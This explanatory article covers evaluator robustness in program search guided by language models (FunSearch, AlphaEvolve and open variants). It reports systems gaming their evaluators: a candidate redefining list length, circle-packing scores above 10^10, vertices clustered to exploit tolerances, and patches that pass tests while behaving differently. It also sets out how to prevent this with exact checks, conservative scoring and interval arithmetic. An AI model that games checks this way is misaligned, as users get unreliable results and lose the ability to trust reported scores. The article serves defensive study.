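# Evaluator Robustness in Program Search Guided by Language Models

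## How the search works and what the evaluator does in it

Program search guided by a language model looks for good code, or mathematical objects that code can produce, by trial and selection on a large scale. A language model writes a program, the *candidate*. A separate piece of code, the *evaluator*, runs the candidate, checks its output and returns one or more scores. The system stores scored candidates in a *population* and puts a few of the better ones into the prompt from which the model writes the next candidate. The method descends from evolutionary algorithms, which have long developed programs through random edits and selection, but it uses a language model to make the edits.

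Google DeepMind's FunSearch (2023) used this loop to get new results on open mathematical problems, and its successor AlphaEvolve (2025) extended it to whole code files. In both, the goal enters the search mainly through the evaluator. Romera-Paredes and colleagues (2023), in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*, believed that FunSearch's model made little use of the problem's context and supplied varied, syntactically correct programs with an occasional interesting idea. Scores directed the search. AlphaEvolve's prompts can include far more about the problem, but it still selects programs by score. The people running a search have an *intended goal*, which may be hard to express in code, and they get back candidates that do well on whatever the evaluator measures.

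### A problem with an exact check

FunSearch's best-known result concerns cap sets. A cap set is a set of vectors, each made of n digits that are 0, 1 or 2, in which no three different vectors add up to all zeros. Vectors are added digit by digit modulo 3, so 2 + 2 gives 1. Geometrically, no three vectors in a cap set lie on a line, if lines may wrap around the edges of the grid. The problem is to find the largest cap set for a given n.

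For n = 2 there are nine vectors. The four vectors (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) form a cap set because no three of them add up to (0,0). The possible sums are (2,2), (2,1), (1,2) and (1,1). Adding any fifth vector completes a line. For instance, (2,2) forms a line with (0,0) and (1,1). Mathematicians know the exact maximum size of a cap set only up to n = 6. For n = 8 there are 6,561 vectors and about 3^1600 possibilities, too many to search by brute force.

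Checking a proposed set is easy by comparison. For any two vectors a and b, exactly one vector, −a − b modulo 3, brings their sum to zero. The checker computes this third vector for every pair in the set and checks whether it is also in the set. A set of 512 vectors has 130,816 pairs, few enough for a computer to check all of them quickly instead of taking a sample. The arithmetic uses whole numbers, so there is no rounding. The score is the number of vectors in the set, which is also what the mathematicians want to increase.

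Few problems can be evaluated this cleanly. FunSearch's other main example was online bin packing, where items of various sizes arrive one at a time and a rule must assign each to a bin, using as few bins as possible. Here the search is meant to produce the rule itself, and an evaluator can only measure the rule on chosen instances. For one benchmark, Romera-Paredes and colleagues evolved their rules on 20 generated instances of 120 items, chose among the results on 20 instances of 250 items, and then tested on a standard library of instances. The bin count is exact for each instance tested, but it only estimates how well the rule will do on others.

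### One turn of the loop

To find cap sets, FunSearch has the model write a short Python function, `priority`, that assigns a number to each vector. Fixed, human-written code then builds the set greedily. It repeatedly adds the vector with the highest number and removes every vector that would complete a zero sum with the new one and an earlier one, until none are left. The model's function controls only the order in which vectors are considered. Ellenberg, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who wrote an open reimplementation of FunSearch, call this a "hard-soft" setting in *Generative Modeling for Mathematical Discovery* (2025), because the model's program may be imprecise when rigorous code supervises it. A poor `priority` function produces a small but still valid cap set, so the scoring function for this problem only has to count vectors.

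A run starts from a function that returns 0 for every vector. FunSearch splits its population into ten "islands" that evolve separately. To build a prompt, it picks an island at random and then two programs from that island, strongly favouring high scores and, among programs with equal scores, short code. It groups programs with identical scores and picks a group with probability proportional to exp(s/T), where s is the group's score and T is a "temperature" that starts at 0.1, falls, and then resets. If s is the size of a single cap set, then at T = 0.1 a group that is one vector ahead is about 22,000 times (e^10) as likely to be picked as the group just behind it, so a tiny lead is enough to take over an island.

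The prompt lists the two programs in ascending order of score, renamed `priority_v0` and `priority_v1`, and ends with the header of a function called `priority_v2`. The model writes the body four times per prompt. Evaluators then run each new function in a sandbox, a sealed environment that blocks actions such as internet access. For cap sets, each run is limited to 30 seconds and 2 GB of memory. A program that runs properly and gives valid output is added to the island its parents came from. Every four hours, the system empties the worse half of the islands and restarts each with the best program from a surviving island, so a high-scoring program on one island can become the ancestor of every program on several others.

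In 2023 this procedure found a cap set of 512 vectors in eight dimensions, larger than any found before. Only 4 of 140 runs reached that size. In the search for a related object that gives bounds on cap sets in high dimensions, a successful run went through about two million programs. Repeating that run with an open model on rented machines would cost an estimated $800 to $1,400.

### AlphaEvolve and the open systems

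AlphaEvolve keeps the loop and changes its proportions. The model usually returns edits to an existing program, as blocks of old code to find and new code to put in their place, and the user marks which parts of the codebase are open to such edits. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, set the two systems side by side:

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | one Python function, up to 10–20 lines | a whole code file, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
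| Model samples used | millions | thousands suffice |
| One evaluation | at most about 20 minutes on one CPU | can run for hours, in parallel, on accelerators |

Because AlphaEvolve needs far fewer samples than FunSearch, its developers consider it feasible to spend around 100 compute-hours evaluating a single candidate. The two systems also give the model different information about scores. A FunSearch prompt shows only which of two programs scored higher, while an AlphaEvolve prompt usually includes the earlier programs' outputs and their scores, with the name of each metric, so the model can see what the evaluator rewards.

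Google offered AlphaEvolve to cloud customers in a private preview and opened it to all of them on 9 July 2026. *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026) describes customer runs that are small by FunSearch's standards. The retailer Coolblue improved a demand forecast in 200 iterations, a university group modelling mortality rates used about 500 evaluations, and the payments company Klarna went through nearly 6,000 candidates in three weeks. An experiment generates 100 programs by default and 100,000 at most, according to Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference*.

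AlphaEvolve's code is closed, but several groups have built open systems on the same plan. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) lists OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve among those that appeared after AlphaEvolve's release. *CODEEVOLVE* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) presents another, CodeEvolve. Given the same model and evaluation budget as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, CodeEvolve found the best solution of the three on six of nine benchmark problems. It also favors high-scoring programs less strongly than FunSearch does. When it refines good programs, it picks a parent with probability inversely proportional to the program's rank, so the best program is twice as likely to be picked as the second best, regardless of the gap between their scores.

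### Search mode

Calling a language model takes much more time and compute than scoring most mathematical objects. Suppose the task is to find a graph on 50 vertices with as many edges as possible and no cycles of length three or four. Ordinary local search adds or removes an edge and keeps the change if the score improves. It can try an enormous number of graphs in the time a model takes to write one program. If each program builds just one graph, the model-guided search has to find a better graph in far fewer attempts.

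Georgiev and colleagues got around this with *search mode*, their default when they wanted a good construction and did not need a readable program. In search mode, each candidate is itself a search procedure. It has a fixed time budget, say 100 seconds (Novikov and colleagues mention 1,000), to find the best object it can, and the evaluator scores the candidate by that object alone. A single model call can therefore lead to a search through millions of constructions.

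The number of candidates therefore understates how many objects a search-mode run scores. FunSearch's two million programs built a few million sets at most. A thousand search-mode candidates that each try a million constructions test a billion, in about 28 CPU-hours at 100 seconds per candidate, but the run records only a thousand scores. If the scoring rule is wrong for one object in a hundred million, a FunSearch run of that size would probably never encounter the error. The search-mode run would be expected to encounter it about ten times even if its candidates picked objects at random, and a good search procedure instead favours whatever the evaluator rewards.

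In search mode, each candidate also receives the best construction found so far and has to improve on it. Procedures that make large, rough gains tend to win early in a run, and those that refine a nearly finished object tend to win later, so the final construction often comes from a series of procedures. A score therefore depends on both the program and the object it started from. If the evaluator mistakenly accepts an object and it scores well, later candidates build on it.

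### Who writes the evaluator, and what happens to failures

The user usually writes the evaluator. In the cloud version of AlphaEvolve, Google supplies the language models, the database of programs and the component that assembles prompts. According to Google Cloud's *Logical flow and architecture of the Cloud AlphaEvolve agent*, the customer designs and implements the evaluator because the right metrics depend on the customer's business. The customer also runs it, on machines that fetch new candidates from Google, execute them and send back scores. AlphaEvolve never executes the evaluator itself, as Google Cloud's *Quantify the optimization target* explains, so Google's side of the loop has no independent way to check the scores it receives.

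Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems and usually needed no more than a few hours to set one up. They were experts, and the problems came with precise definitions. Someone who wants a better warehouse route or demand forecast has to decide what to measure before writing any code.

The score also needs to be graded, because a bare pass or fail gives the search no way to rank failing programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues excluded theorem proving from FunSearch's scope because nobody had a rich enough score for a half-finished proof. For a logic problem with many clauses, by contrast, the number of satisfied clauses works well. Google likewise advises its customers to use continuous scores where possible. People who write evaluators will therefore often replace a yes-or-no goal with a quantity that rises as programs get closer to it, and this is another point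 at which the score can diverge from the intended goal.

Many candidates crash, run out of time or memory, or return an invalid answer, and the systems differ in how they handle these failures.

FunSearch discards programs that fail evaluation, along with any new function that calls an earlier version from the prompt. However, the published pseudocode runs a candidate on each test input separately and stores it if it passes at least one, recording scores only for the inputs it passed. If the overall score is a plain average of the recorded scores, a program can raise its average by crashing on inputs where it would have scored badly.

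CodeEvolve gives a failed candidate a fitness of zero and saves its error log, which can go into later prompts to give the model some information about the failure. Zero is safe there because CodeEvolve's fitness scores are never negative. It can be a bad choice on Google's AlphaEvolve service, which always maximises. A customer who wants a fast program submits the running time with a minus sign, so a crashed program with a score of 0 would beat every program that works. Google tells customers to aim for evaluations of about 10 minutes or less and to have their own scripts stop any candidate after 30 minutes at the latest. The script should then submit a severe penalty, such as −100,000, with a short note on the cause. If the script hangs or crashes along with the candidate, no score goes back, and the candidate stays locked in Google's queue.

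## What it means for an evaluator to be robust

Let S(p) be the score the evaluator gives to candidate p, and let V(p) be the score, on the same scale, that p would get from an evaluator that measured exactly what the user wants. S and V agree for FunSearch's cap sets but can differ for its bin-packing rules, which are scored on a few chosen instances.

An *exploit* is a candidate p that scores highly because of a gap between the evaluator and the intended goal. Its score S(p) is larger than V(p), and it would rank lower without the excess. This definition does not depend on the model's intentions, so it covers bugs that accidentally inflate a score as well as deliberate tricks.

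Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. One of them reported a candidate that defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant for it. In Python, an object's class supplies the method that computes its length, so a candidate that returns its own kind of list can set the length to any number. If the evaluator scores by length, the candidate can inflate S without changing V.

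### Soundness and robustness

An evaluator is *sound* if it never accepts an invalid output, whatever candidate produced it. The pairwise check for cap sets is mathematically sound, but the code that implements it must be sound too. An evaluator that took the number of vectors from a candidate's own object, instead of counting them itself, would be unsound even though the rule is correct. FunSearch largely avoids this problem because fixed code builds and counts the set.

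An evaluator is *robust for a given search* if it does not rank any exploit the search finds above the best genuine candidate the search finds. The search here includes the model, the prompts, the selection rule and the number of candidates.

Neither property implies the other. A checker that wrongly accepted some invalid cap sets, but only ones with fewer than ten vectors, would be unsound yet harmless, because no set that small could get the top score. A bin-packing evaluator can verify that every item is in a bin and no bin overflows, and still give its top score to a rule that does badly on future items.

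A programmer can sometimes prove soundness in advance from the checker's code. Robustness has to be tested empirically, and an evaluator can lose it when the search changes, even if nobody changes the evaluator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) reports an example from a standard problem, placing 26 non-overlapping circles in a unit square to maximize the sum of their radii. A second language model reviewed the candidates for exploits. It flagged 7.8% of candidates in one configuration and 16.6% in another when the stronger of two OpenAI models wrote the programs, and none when the cheaper model wrote them. The cheaper model produced only about 100 candidates per run, but at a rate of 7.8% the reviewer would have flagged about eight of them.

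The reviewer may have missed some, so the runs without a reviewer are better evidence. In those runs, the stronger model's searches reported top scores above 10^10 on a problem where the best packings score about 2.636. The cheaper model's searches scored no higher than 2.636. Two runs per configuration give only rough rates, but the same scoring function was robust for the cheaper model's searches and useless for the stronger model's.

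A similar pattern appears in SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bug-fixing tasks whose tests decide whether a patch passes. For 49 of these tasks, *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) had models try to write patches that pass the tests but behave differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. The models were deliberately looking for such patches, so these rates don't measure how often an ordinary search would find one by accident.

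*Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) studies language models that grade answers, and separately measures how often a grader accepts a given bogus answer and how often the model in training produces it. An exploit occurs only when the model produces such an answer and the grader accepts it. The grader's acceptance rate for the specific strings a model produces can differ by up to 67 percentage points from the average for their type, so testing a general type of exploit can miss the variant that matters.

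### The formal definition of reward hacking

The closest formal relative of robustness comes from reinforcement learning, where a program learns a *policy*, a rule for choosing actions, from numerical rewards. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two reward functions *hackable* if they ever rank two policies in opposite orders. In the notation used here, S and V are hackable if there are candidates p and q with

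S(p) > S(q) and V(p) < V(q).

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the reward counts only the attic, the pair of reward and true value is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns a higher reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). If the reward counts the attic and the bedroom, a plan with a higher reward is never worth less to the owner, because the kitchen is the only uncounted room and is worth no more than a counted one. Every cleaning plan is valid in both cases, so soundness does not determine whether the pair is hackable.

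Skalse and colleagues proved that avoiding all reversals is very hard. If policies may choose actions at random with any probabilities, two reward functions are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. This is because expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state, and two non-constant linear functions that don't rank all policies identically will rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Considering only policies that score close to the best possible does not help. But for a finite set of policies, they proved that an imperfect but unhackable reward always exists, provided the policies don't all behave the same way.

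A program search tests finitely many candidates, so the impossibility result does not directly apply to it. However, the result for finite sets gives no reason to think that a particular evaluator is one of the safe ones.

Unhackability is also stricter than a search needs. It rules out reversals between two mediocre candidates, which cannot affect the winner unless they mislead the search along the way. It also treats an excellent candidate with a low score as seriously as a bad one with a high score. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" for this reason, and suggest weighting reversals by the chance that the optimiser meets them. They also point out that a hackable reward need not lead to hacking in practice. Robustness for a given search is a crude version of this weighting, because it counts an exploit only if the search reaches it and it wins.

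*Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a weaker standard. It starts from a reward that correlates with the true goal under some baseline policy, and calls the reward hackable if optimising it gives a worse result than the baseline. For program search, a natural baseline is the starting program. An exploit slightly better than that program would then not count as reward hacking, even if it displaced a much better genuine candidate, so the definition is too lenient for judging the winning program.

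### The argument that evaluation guards against false statements

The developers of these systems have offered the evaluator as an answer to language models' well-known tendency to state falsehoods fluently. *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* describes the evaluator as a guard against "confabulations and incorrect ideas", and Google DeepMind's announcement of the system, *FunSearch* (Fawzi and Romera Paredes, 2023), uses nearly the same words. Novikov and colleagues write that evaluation lets AlphaEvolve "avoid any incorrect suggestions" from its model. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) goes further, claiming that real execution allows long, stable optimisation "without fear of LLM 'hallucinations' or biases."

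Spelled out, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Language models often make false statements, including statements about their own code.
2. Those statements do not affect the score, which comes from running the code.
3. Only candidates with good scores become frequent parents or final results.
4. A high score means high worth under the intended goal.
5. So the search returns something of high worth, however often the model was wrong.

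The premise about running the code holds for FunSearch's cap sets. The score is the number of vectors in the set, even if the model writes a comment saying there are 600. The premise holds less well when a language model supplies part of the score, which is an option in AlphaEvolve. The premise about selection describes how the systems work.

These premises establish that the winner really did get its score. Concluding that the winner is good also requires that the score track the goal. For cap sets, it does by definition. In other problems, the user has to make the score track the goal, and the premises give no reason to think the user has succeeded.

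Filtering by score works on false statements but fails on exploits. Most of a model's mistakes have nothing to do with the score. A wrong idea about geometry, for example, usually produces a bad packing, and selection removes it. An exploit is an error that raises the score, so selection keeps it. Running more candidates therefore makes the search more likely to find exploits as well as good programs.

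Experience with AlphaEvolve supports this. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the problem setup instead of genuine solutions. Bäuerle and colleagues, three of whom co-wrote the AlphaEvolve white paper, call reward hacking a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments, though they do not count the cases. One of their mathematicians said that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The phrase "without fear" is therefore too strong, even though the evaluator removed a great many of the model's mistakes in those experiments.

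### Why taking the maximum matters

A rare exploit would hardly matter to someone who wanted a typical candidate. A search returns the highest scorer out of thousands, which changes the arithmetic. If a fraction q of candidates are exploits and the draws are independent, the chance that N candidates include at least one is

1 − (1 − q)^N.

| Exploit rate | 100 candidates | 8,000 candidates | 2 million candidates |
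|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 9.5% | 99.97% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 55% | nearly 100% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 0.8% | 86% |

The middle column is for a run a little larger than Klarna's, which had nearly 6,000 candidates, and the last column is for a run the size of FunSearch's on the object that bounds cap sets. To keep the chance of at least one exploit below 1% over 8,000 candidates, the exploit rate has to be under about one in 800,000.

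Spot checks are little help when exploits are rare. If one candidate in 1,000 is an exploit, someone who reads 20 candidates picked at random has about a 2% chance of seeing one. The full run almost certainly contains several, and the top-ranked candidate may well be one of them.

An exploit also has to outrank the best genuine candidate to do damage. If only one exploit in ten scores that highly, a rate of one in 1,000 becomes an effective rate of one in 10,000, and the risk over 8,000 candidates falls from near certainty to 55%. But that fraction depends heavily on the problem. In circle packing, genuine candidates cannot exceed a fixed optimum and improve by less as the search approaches it, while a program that corrupts the score has no such limit, as the totals above 10^10 show.

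### How one exploit becomes many

The draws in a real search are not independent, because high-scoring candidates become parents. Once an exploit reaches the top of the population, the search shows it to the model as an example to improve on, and the model's edits often leave the faulty part in place. The edited versions then score well too and become parents themselves.

The settings that Ishibashi and colleagues took from OpenEvolve show how quickly an exploit can spread. Each island holds at most five programs, and 70% of the time the system picks a parent from the top fifth by score, which in a full island is a single program. If that program exploits the evaluator, it is the parent of about 70% of the island's new candidates. After every 50 candidates, the system also copies top programs to the neighbouring island.

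Putting scores in the prompt, as AlphaEvolve usually does, can also lead the model to repeat the exploit, because the prompt then shows that an odd piece of code coincided with a huge gain. The model can build on that code or write a purer version of it. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026) reports a run in which the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit.

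So the calculation above is at best a fair estimate of the wait for the first exploit, and it badly underestimates how many follow. The actual wait can be longer or shorter. Candidates from the same few parents resemble each other, so 8,000 of them explore less than 8,000 independent draws would, and a run may never come near the loophole. But some loopholes slightly raise the scores of programs that exploit them only a little, and selection can then lead the search into them step by step, much faster than chance would.

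Ishibashi and colleagues argue that an exploit which dominates parent selection makes the rest of the search "effectively meaningless." But after they discarded every score above 3, the stronger model's runs without a reviewer had still found a valid packing of 2.63599, as good as the best from the runs with a reviewer. The spread of exploits may still have harmed the search, since the good packings may have come before the exploits took over, or from islands they hadn't reached.

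### Hard cases

The definition of an exploit depends on V, and V is not always obvious.

Some near-solutions can be corrected. For example, a method for multiplying two matrices corresponds to a way of writing a certain three-dimensional array of numbers as a sum of simple terms, with one term for each multiplication. Numerical optimisation tends to produce terms that are almost right, with an entry of 0.4998, say, where the exact method has 0.5, so the method is not exact as written. Novikov and colleagues had their evaluator round every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer to make sure the result was exact. A near-solution that works after rounding is genuine, because the correction is part of the evaluation. An evaluator that accepted small errors instead would give the same credit to near-solutions that no rounding can repair, and those would be exploits.

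A brute-force answer can disappoint a mathematician who hoped for an insight, but whether it is an exploit depends on the goal of the search. Brute force is fine in search mode, where any good construction will do. When Georgiev and colleagues wanted a pattern that holds for every size n, they switched to *generalizer mode*, in which the evaluator tests one program over a range of values of n. In effect, they changed S to match a different V. A user who wants a general pattern but scores only a single n will get brute-force answers that are valid but are exploits relative to that goal.

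This makes the definition somewhat hard to apply, because people often work out what they want only after seeing results. Bäuerle and colleagues found that their mathematicians discovered objectives through repeated experiments. If V may change after the fact, a user can call any unwelcome winner an exploit. It seems more honest to say in such cases that the goal has changed, and to reserve "exploit" for candidates the user would have rejected under the goal they had at the time.

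An unforeseen trick is an exploit only if it fails to do the intended job. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Let the Barbarians In*, applied open systems of this kind to a load-balancing problem. Some language models consist of many sub-networks called experts, and the task is to decide how many copies of each expert to run so that the work is spread evenly over the processors. One search arrived at Hamilton's method, an old rule for dividing seats in the US Congress among the states. A hint from the researchers about proportional allocation led the model to this method, which contributed to a large speed-up. Another candidate also scored well, but it achieved its excellent balance by assigning zero weight to 97% of the experts, which Hamilton's method had kept in use.

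The last case is a program that works only on the tested inputs. *Harmony Harness* (2026) describes searches that evolved programs for repairing security bugs. Several candidates hard-coded the pattern of the test cases. One treated every bug as a particular kind of invalid memory read, reached through text-decoding code, and sent every repair down that path. Such a program is an exploit because the goal was to repair bugs in general. If the goal is only to build a large cap set in eight dimensions, a program that does so but fails in every other dimension is not an exploit.

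### Noise and overfitting

A score can exceed a candidate's worth for more ordinary reasons too. Let Ŝ(p) be the score from a single evaluation, S(p) the average over repeated evaluations on the same inputs, and S*(p) the average the same scoring code would give over all the inputs that matter. Then

Ŝ(p) − V(p) = [Ŝ(p) − S(p)] + [S(p) − S*(p)] + [S*(p) − V(p)].

The first bracket is noise, the second is overfitting to the tested inputs, and the third is the error in the scoring rule itself.

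Cheng and colleagues treat noise, overfitting and reward hacking as separate problems. In their simulations of network traffic, start times varied randomly within 10 milliseconds, so identical code could get different scores. Selecting the candidate with the highest score makes the effect of this noise worse. Among 8,000 candidates of equal worth with normally distributed noise, the luckiest will score about 3.8 standard deviations above its true level. It ranks first only by chance, and a second evaluation will usually give it a lower score. Cheng and colleagues recommend using the median of several evaluations.

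Evaluating a program again on the same inputs doesn't reveal overfitting, but testing it on new inputs can. Cheng and colleagues evolved rules for running jobs on cheap cloud machines that can become unavailable, and the rules did worse on unseen conditions when the evaluator had used only one pattern of availability. Overfitting is not inevitable, however. FunSearch's bin-packing rule, evolved on small instances, used 5.30% more bins than a theoretical minimum on benchmark instances of that size, compared with 5.81% for the standard "best fit" rule. Its lead was larger on the largest instances in the same benchmark, where it used 2.47% more bins than the minimum and best fit used 4.94% more.

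Overfitting and exploits differ by degree. A rule that packs bins well everywhere, and slightly better on the tested instances, has overfitted a little. The bug-repair programs with the test cases written into them have overfitted so much that their scores are almost no evidence of how well they do the task, so it makes sense to call them exploits even though their fault lies in the second bracket. Held-out tests are good at catching both, but they don't catch the list with a redefined length, which gets the same false score on every input. Stopping that exploit requires someone to change the scoring code or read the candidate.

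## Rounding errors and tolerances

FunSearch's cap-set check uses whole numbers, so the computer computes it exactly. Problems about circles, spheres and curves use real numbers, which a computer normally stores only approximately. The person who writes the evaluator has to decide how large an error to allow, and a search can use that allowance to raise its score.

### Why a checker needs a tolerance

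Computers usually store real numbers in *floating point*, a binary version of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. The most common format, double precision, keeps 53 binary digits (about 16 decimal digits) and rounds the result of each operation to fit. The number 0.1 has no finite binary expansion, so the computer rounds it when storing it. In double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 exceeds 0.3 by about 5.6 × 10^-17.

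Two circles with radii 0.1 and 0.2 whose centres are 0.3 apart touch without overlapping, which packing problems allow. But a checker that tests whether 0.1 + 0.2 is at most 0.3 will report an overlap because of rounding. Good packings have many such contacts. Agarwal (2026), in *A Power-Diagram Upper Bound for Twenty-Six Variable-Radius Disks in a Square*, cites a count of 78 in the best known packing of 26 circles. If rounding independently caused each contact to fail with probability 0.1, the packing would pass a strict check about once in 3,700 tries.

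Designers therefore add a *tolerance* ε, so the test a ≤ b becomes a ≤ b + ε. A typical choice is one millionth, more than ten billion times the rounding error in the example. The tolerance is this large because numerical optimisers usually stop a little short of an exact solution, but it also lets the checker accept violations much larger than rounding errors.

### Vertices in almost the same place

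Terence Tao's blog post *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes how AlphaEvolve exploited the tolerance in an equality check. The task was to find a polygon in which every vertex is equidistant from four other vertices. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve "promptly placed many of the points in virtually the same location", so the differences between their distances fell within the tolerance.

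The triangle inequality explains why this works. For any points p, q and q′,

|d(p, q) − d(p, q′)| ≤ d(q, q′),

because going from p to q by way of q′ can't be shorter than going directly, and the same holds with q and q′ swapped. If four vertices lie within ε of each other, their distances from any other point differ by at most ε, so they pass as equidistant from everywhere.

Two such clusters are enough to make the checker accept a polygon that is nowhere near a solution. Four points close together at the top of a circle of radius 1, and four more close together at the bottom, are the vertices of a convex polygon. Each vertex is nearly the same distance from all four points of the opposite cluster. Yet no vertex has even three others at exactly the same distance, because a second circle centred on that vertex crosses the first at most twice.

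A smaller tolerance doesn't help, because the points can move closer together. Even a tolerance of zero fails in floating point. The squared distances from (0, −1) to (0, 1) and (10^-9, 1) are 4 and 4 + 10^-18, and double precision rounds both to 4. Dividing the differences by the smallest gap between vertices also fails. In the two-cluster example, the distances differ by at most a quarter of the square of the cluster's width, so the ratio still goes to zero as the clusters shrink. Requiring neighbouring vertices to be at least 0.01 apart rules out this polygon, since its distances then differ by up to about 0.0002. It doesn't show whether some other, well-spread polygon is a solution or only very close to one.

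Tao recommends exact arithmetic or interval arithmetic, along with scores that assume the worst case wherever a measurement is uncertain.

### Twenty-six circles

A tolerance on an inequality can be much less harmful. In *OpenEvolve*, Sharma states the circle-packing task with no overlaps allowed and aims to match AlphaEvolve's sum of radii, about 2.635. But OpenEvolve's checker allows an error of 0.000001, according to *ShinkaEvolve* (2025).

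If ε is that error, two circles whose centres are a distance d apart pass when their radii add up to at most d + ε, and a circle passes at a wall when its radius exceeds its centre's distance from the wall by at most ε. Adding ε/2 to every radius in a valid packing raises each sum of two radii by ε and each single radius by ε/2, so every check still passes. The total score rises by 26 × ε/2 = 13ε, or 0.000013.

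The unused half of the wall allowance has the same effect as enlarging the square to a side of 1 + ε, so the search can also scale up the whole arrangement and add another 2.6ε to the score. Together the two steps add about 15.6ε, or 0.0000156. The tolerance cannot raise the score any further above the best valid sum, because reversing the two steps turns any packing that passes into a valid one.

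That amount has to be compared with the differences between published results. *EvoDuet* (2026) presents a system that evolves web searches alongside its programs, and reports the highest sum in the table below. The exact packing is Agarwal's.

| Packing of 26 circles | Sum of radii | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Record before AlphaEvolve | 2.634 | |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.6358 | 0.0018 |
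| ShinkaEvolve, run with a strict check | 2.635977709 | between 0.0001 and 0.0002 |
| Exact rational packing | 2.635983084917608 | 0.0000054 |
| EvoDuet | 2.635983084918461 | 0.0000000000009 |

AlphaEvolve's improvement is more than a hundred times what the tolerance could have contributed. Assumpção and colleagues report that CodeEvolve beats AlphaEvolve's published scores on both circles-in-a-square problems. For 26 circles, a packing that matches the best known sum beats AlphaEvolve by more than a tolerance of one millionth could explain. The tolerance matters for the closer results further down the table. The gap between ShinkaEvolve's strict run and the exact packing is only a third of what the tolerance in OpenEvolve's checker could add to a score. A tolerance that was harmless when the target was 2.635 is too loose for comparing results that agree to five decimal places.

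This casts some doubt on the best packings from Ishibashi and colleagues' runs, which scored 2.63599. That score is between 0.000002 and 0.000012 higher than the exact packing's, and a tolerance of one millionth could account for the whole difference. The runs may instead have found a new record, but the tolerance seems the more likely explanation.

The difference in the last row is tiny, but tens of thousands of times larger than the error from storing a single radius in double precision. Agarwal's packing may be slightly smaller than it could be, or EvoDuet's may contain overlaps too small for its check to detect. An exact check of EvoDuet's coordinates would show which explanation is right.

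### Shrinking the circles

Overlapping circles are easy to repair. If no constraint is off by more than ε, subtracting ε from every radius makes the packing valid and lowers the sum of the 26 radii by 26ε. *ShinkaEvolve* reports this kind of repair for its main result, which came from a run with OpenEvolve's checker. Reducing each radius by 10^-8 was enough, which lowers the sum by only 0.00000026. No two circles can therefore have overlapped by more than 2 × 10^-8, a fiftieth of what the checker allowed, so the search had barely exploited the tolerance. The strict run in the table was a separate run that used AlphaEvolve's verification code.

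An evaluator can do the shrinking itself. It measures the worst violation, subtracts that amount and a small margin for rounding from every radius, and then adds up the radii. This gives a *conservative score*, in which every approximation error counts against the candidate. Because the shrunken packing is valid, overlap cannot raise the score above the true optimum.

In EvoDuet, the evolved program itself shrinks the radii by a common factor until every constraint holds strictly. According to a comment in its code, a previous version shrank them by 0.05%. Shrinking them by that much lowers the score by about 0.0013, most of what AlphaEvolve gained over the earlier record, so selection strongly favours programs that trim the safety margin. The evaluator should therefore not rely on the candidate program to leave a margin.

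Another design has the evaluator compute a value instead of accepting it from the candidate. In a packing example from *Evolving Local Corrections for Global Constructions in Combinatorics* (2026), the candidate outputs only the centres of the circles and the evaluator computes the radius, so the candidate cannot output a radius that is too large. The evaluator's own calculation is still subject to rounding, and the score may include a small penalty for numerical instability.

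### Exact and interval arithmetic

Agarwal checked the 26-circle packing without any tolerance. The packing is a list of 26 centres and radii, each written with 50 digits after the decimal point, and the checker treats every decimal as an exact fraction. Four wall conditions per circle and one condition for each of the 325 pairs make 429 inequalities. The pair condition normally involves a square root, but squaring both sides gives

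(x_i − x_j)² + (y_i − y_j)² ≥ (r_i + r_j)²,

which needs only addition and multiplication. Multiplying everything by 10^100 turns both sides into whole numbers, and a computer can compare whole numbers of any length exactly. A pair of circles that overlapped by one part in 10^40 would fail.

Some problems involve only whole numbers, so their solutions can be checked without a tolerance. *A Salem-Spencer-Type Construction for Large Subsets of Integer Grids* (2026) uses a set of 281 grid points, found with AlphaEvolve, to build large sets that contain no isosceles right triangle. The paper lists the points in the order that its proof needs and includes the complete verifier and its expected output, so anyone can rerun the check.

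Many square roots and sines, as well as π, can't be written as fractions. *Interval arithmetic* handles them by replacing each number with a lower and an upper bound. It might store π as the interval from 3.14 to 3.15, and 2π is then between 6.28 and 6.30. After each operation, the computer rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true value always stays inside the interval. The calculation proves that a is greater than b if the lower bound for a exceeds the upper bound for b. If the two intervals overlap, the result is inconclusive, and a conservative evaluator treats that as a failure.

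Agarwal used intervals to prove that no packing of 26 circles can have a sum above 2.71692. The best known packing is therefore within about 3.1% of the optimum. An evaluator can also use the bound to reject any higher score as false. This one-line test would have rejected the totals above 10^10 in Ishibashi and colleagues' runs, but it would not catch a score inflated by only 0.00001.

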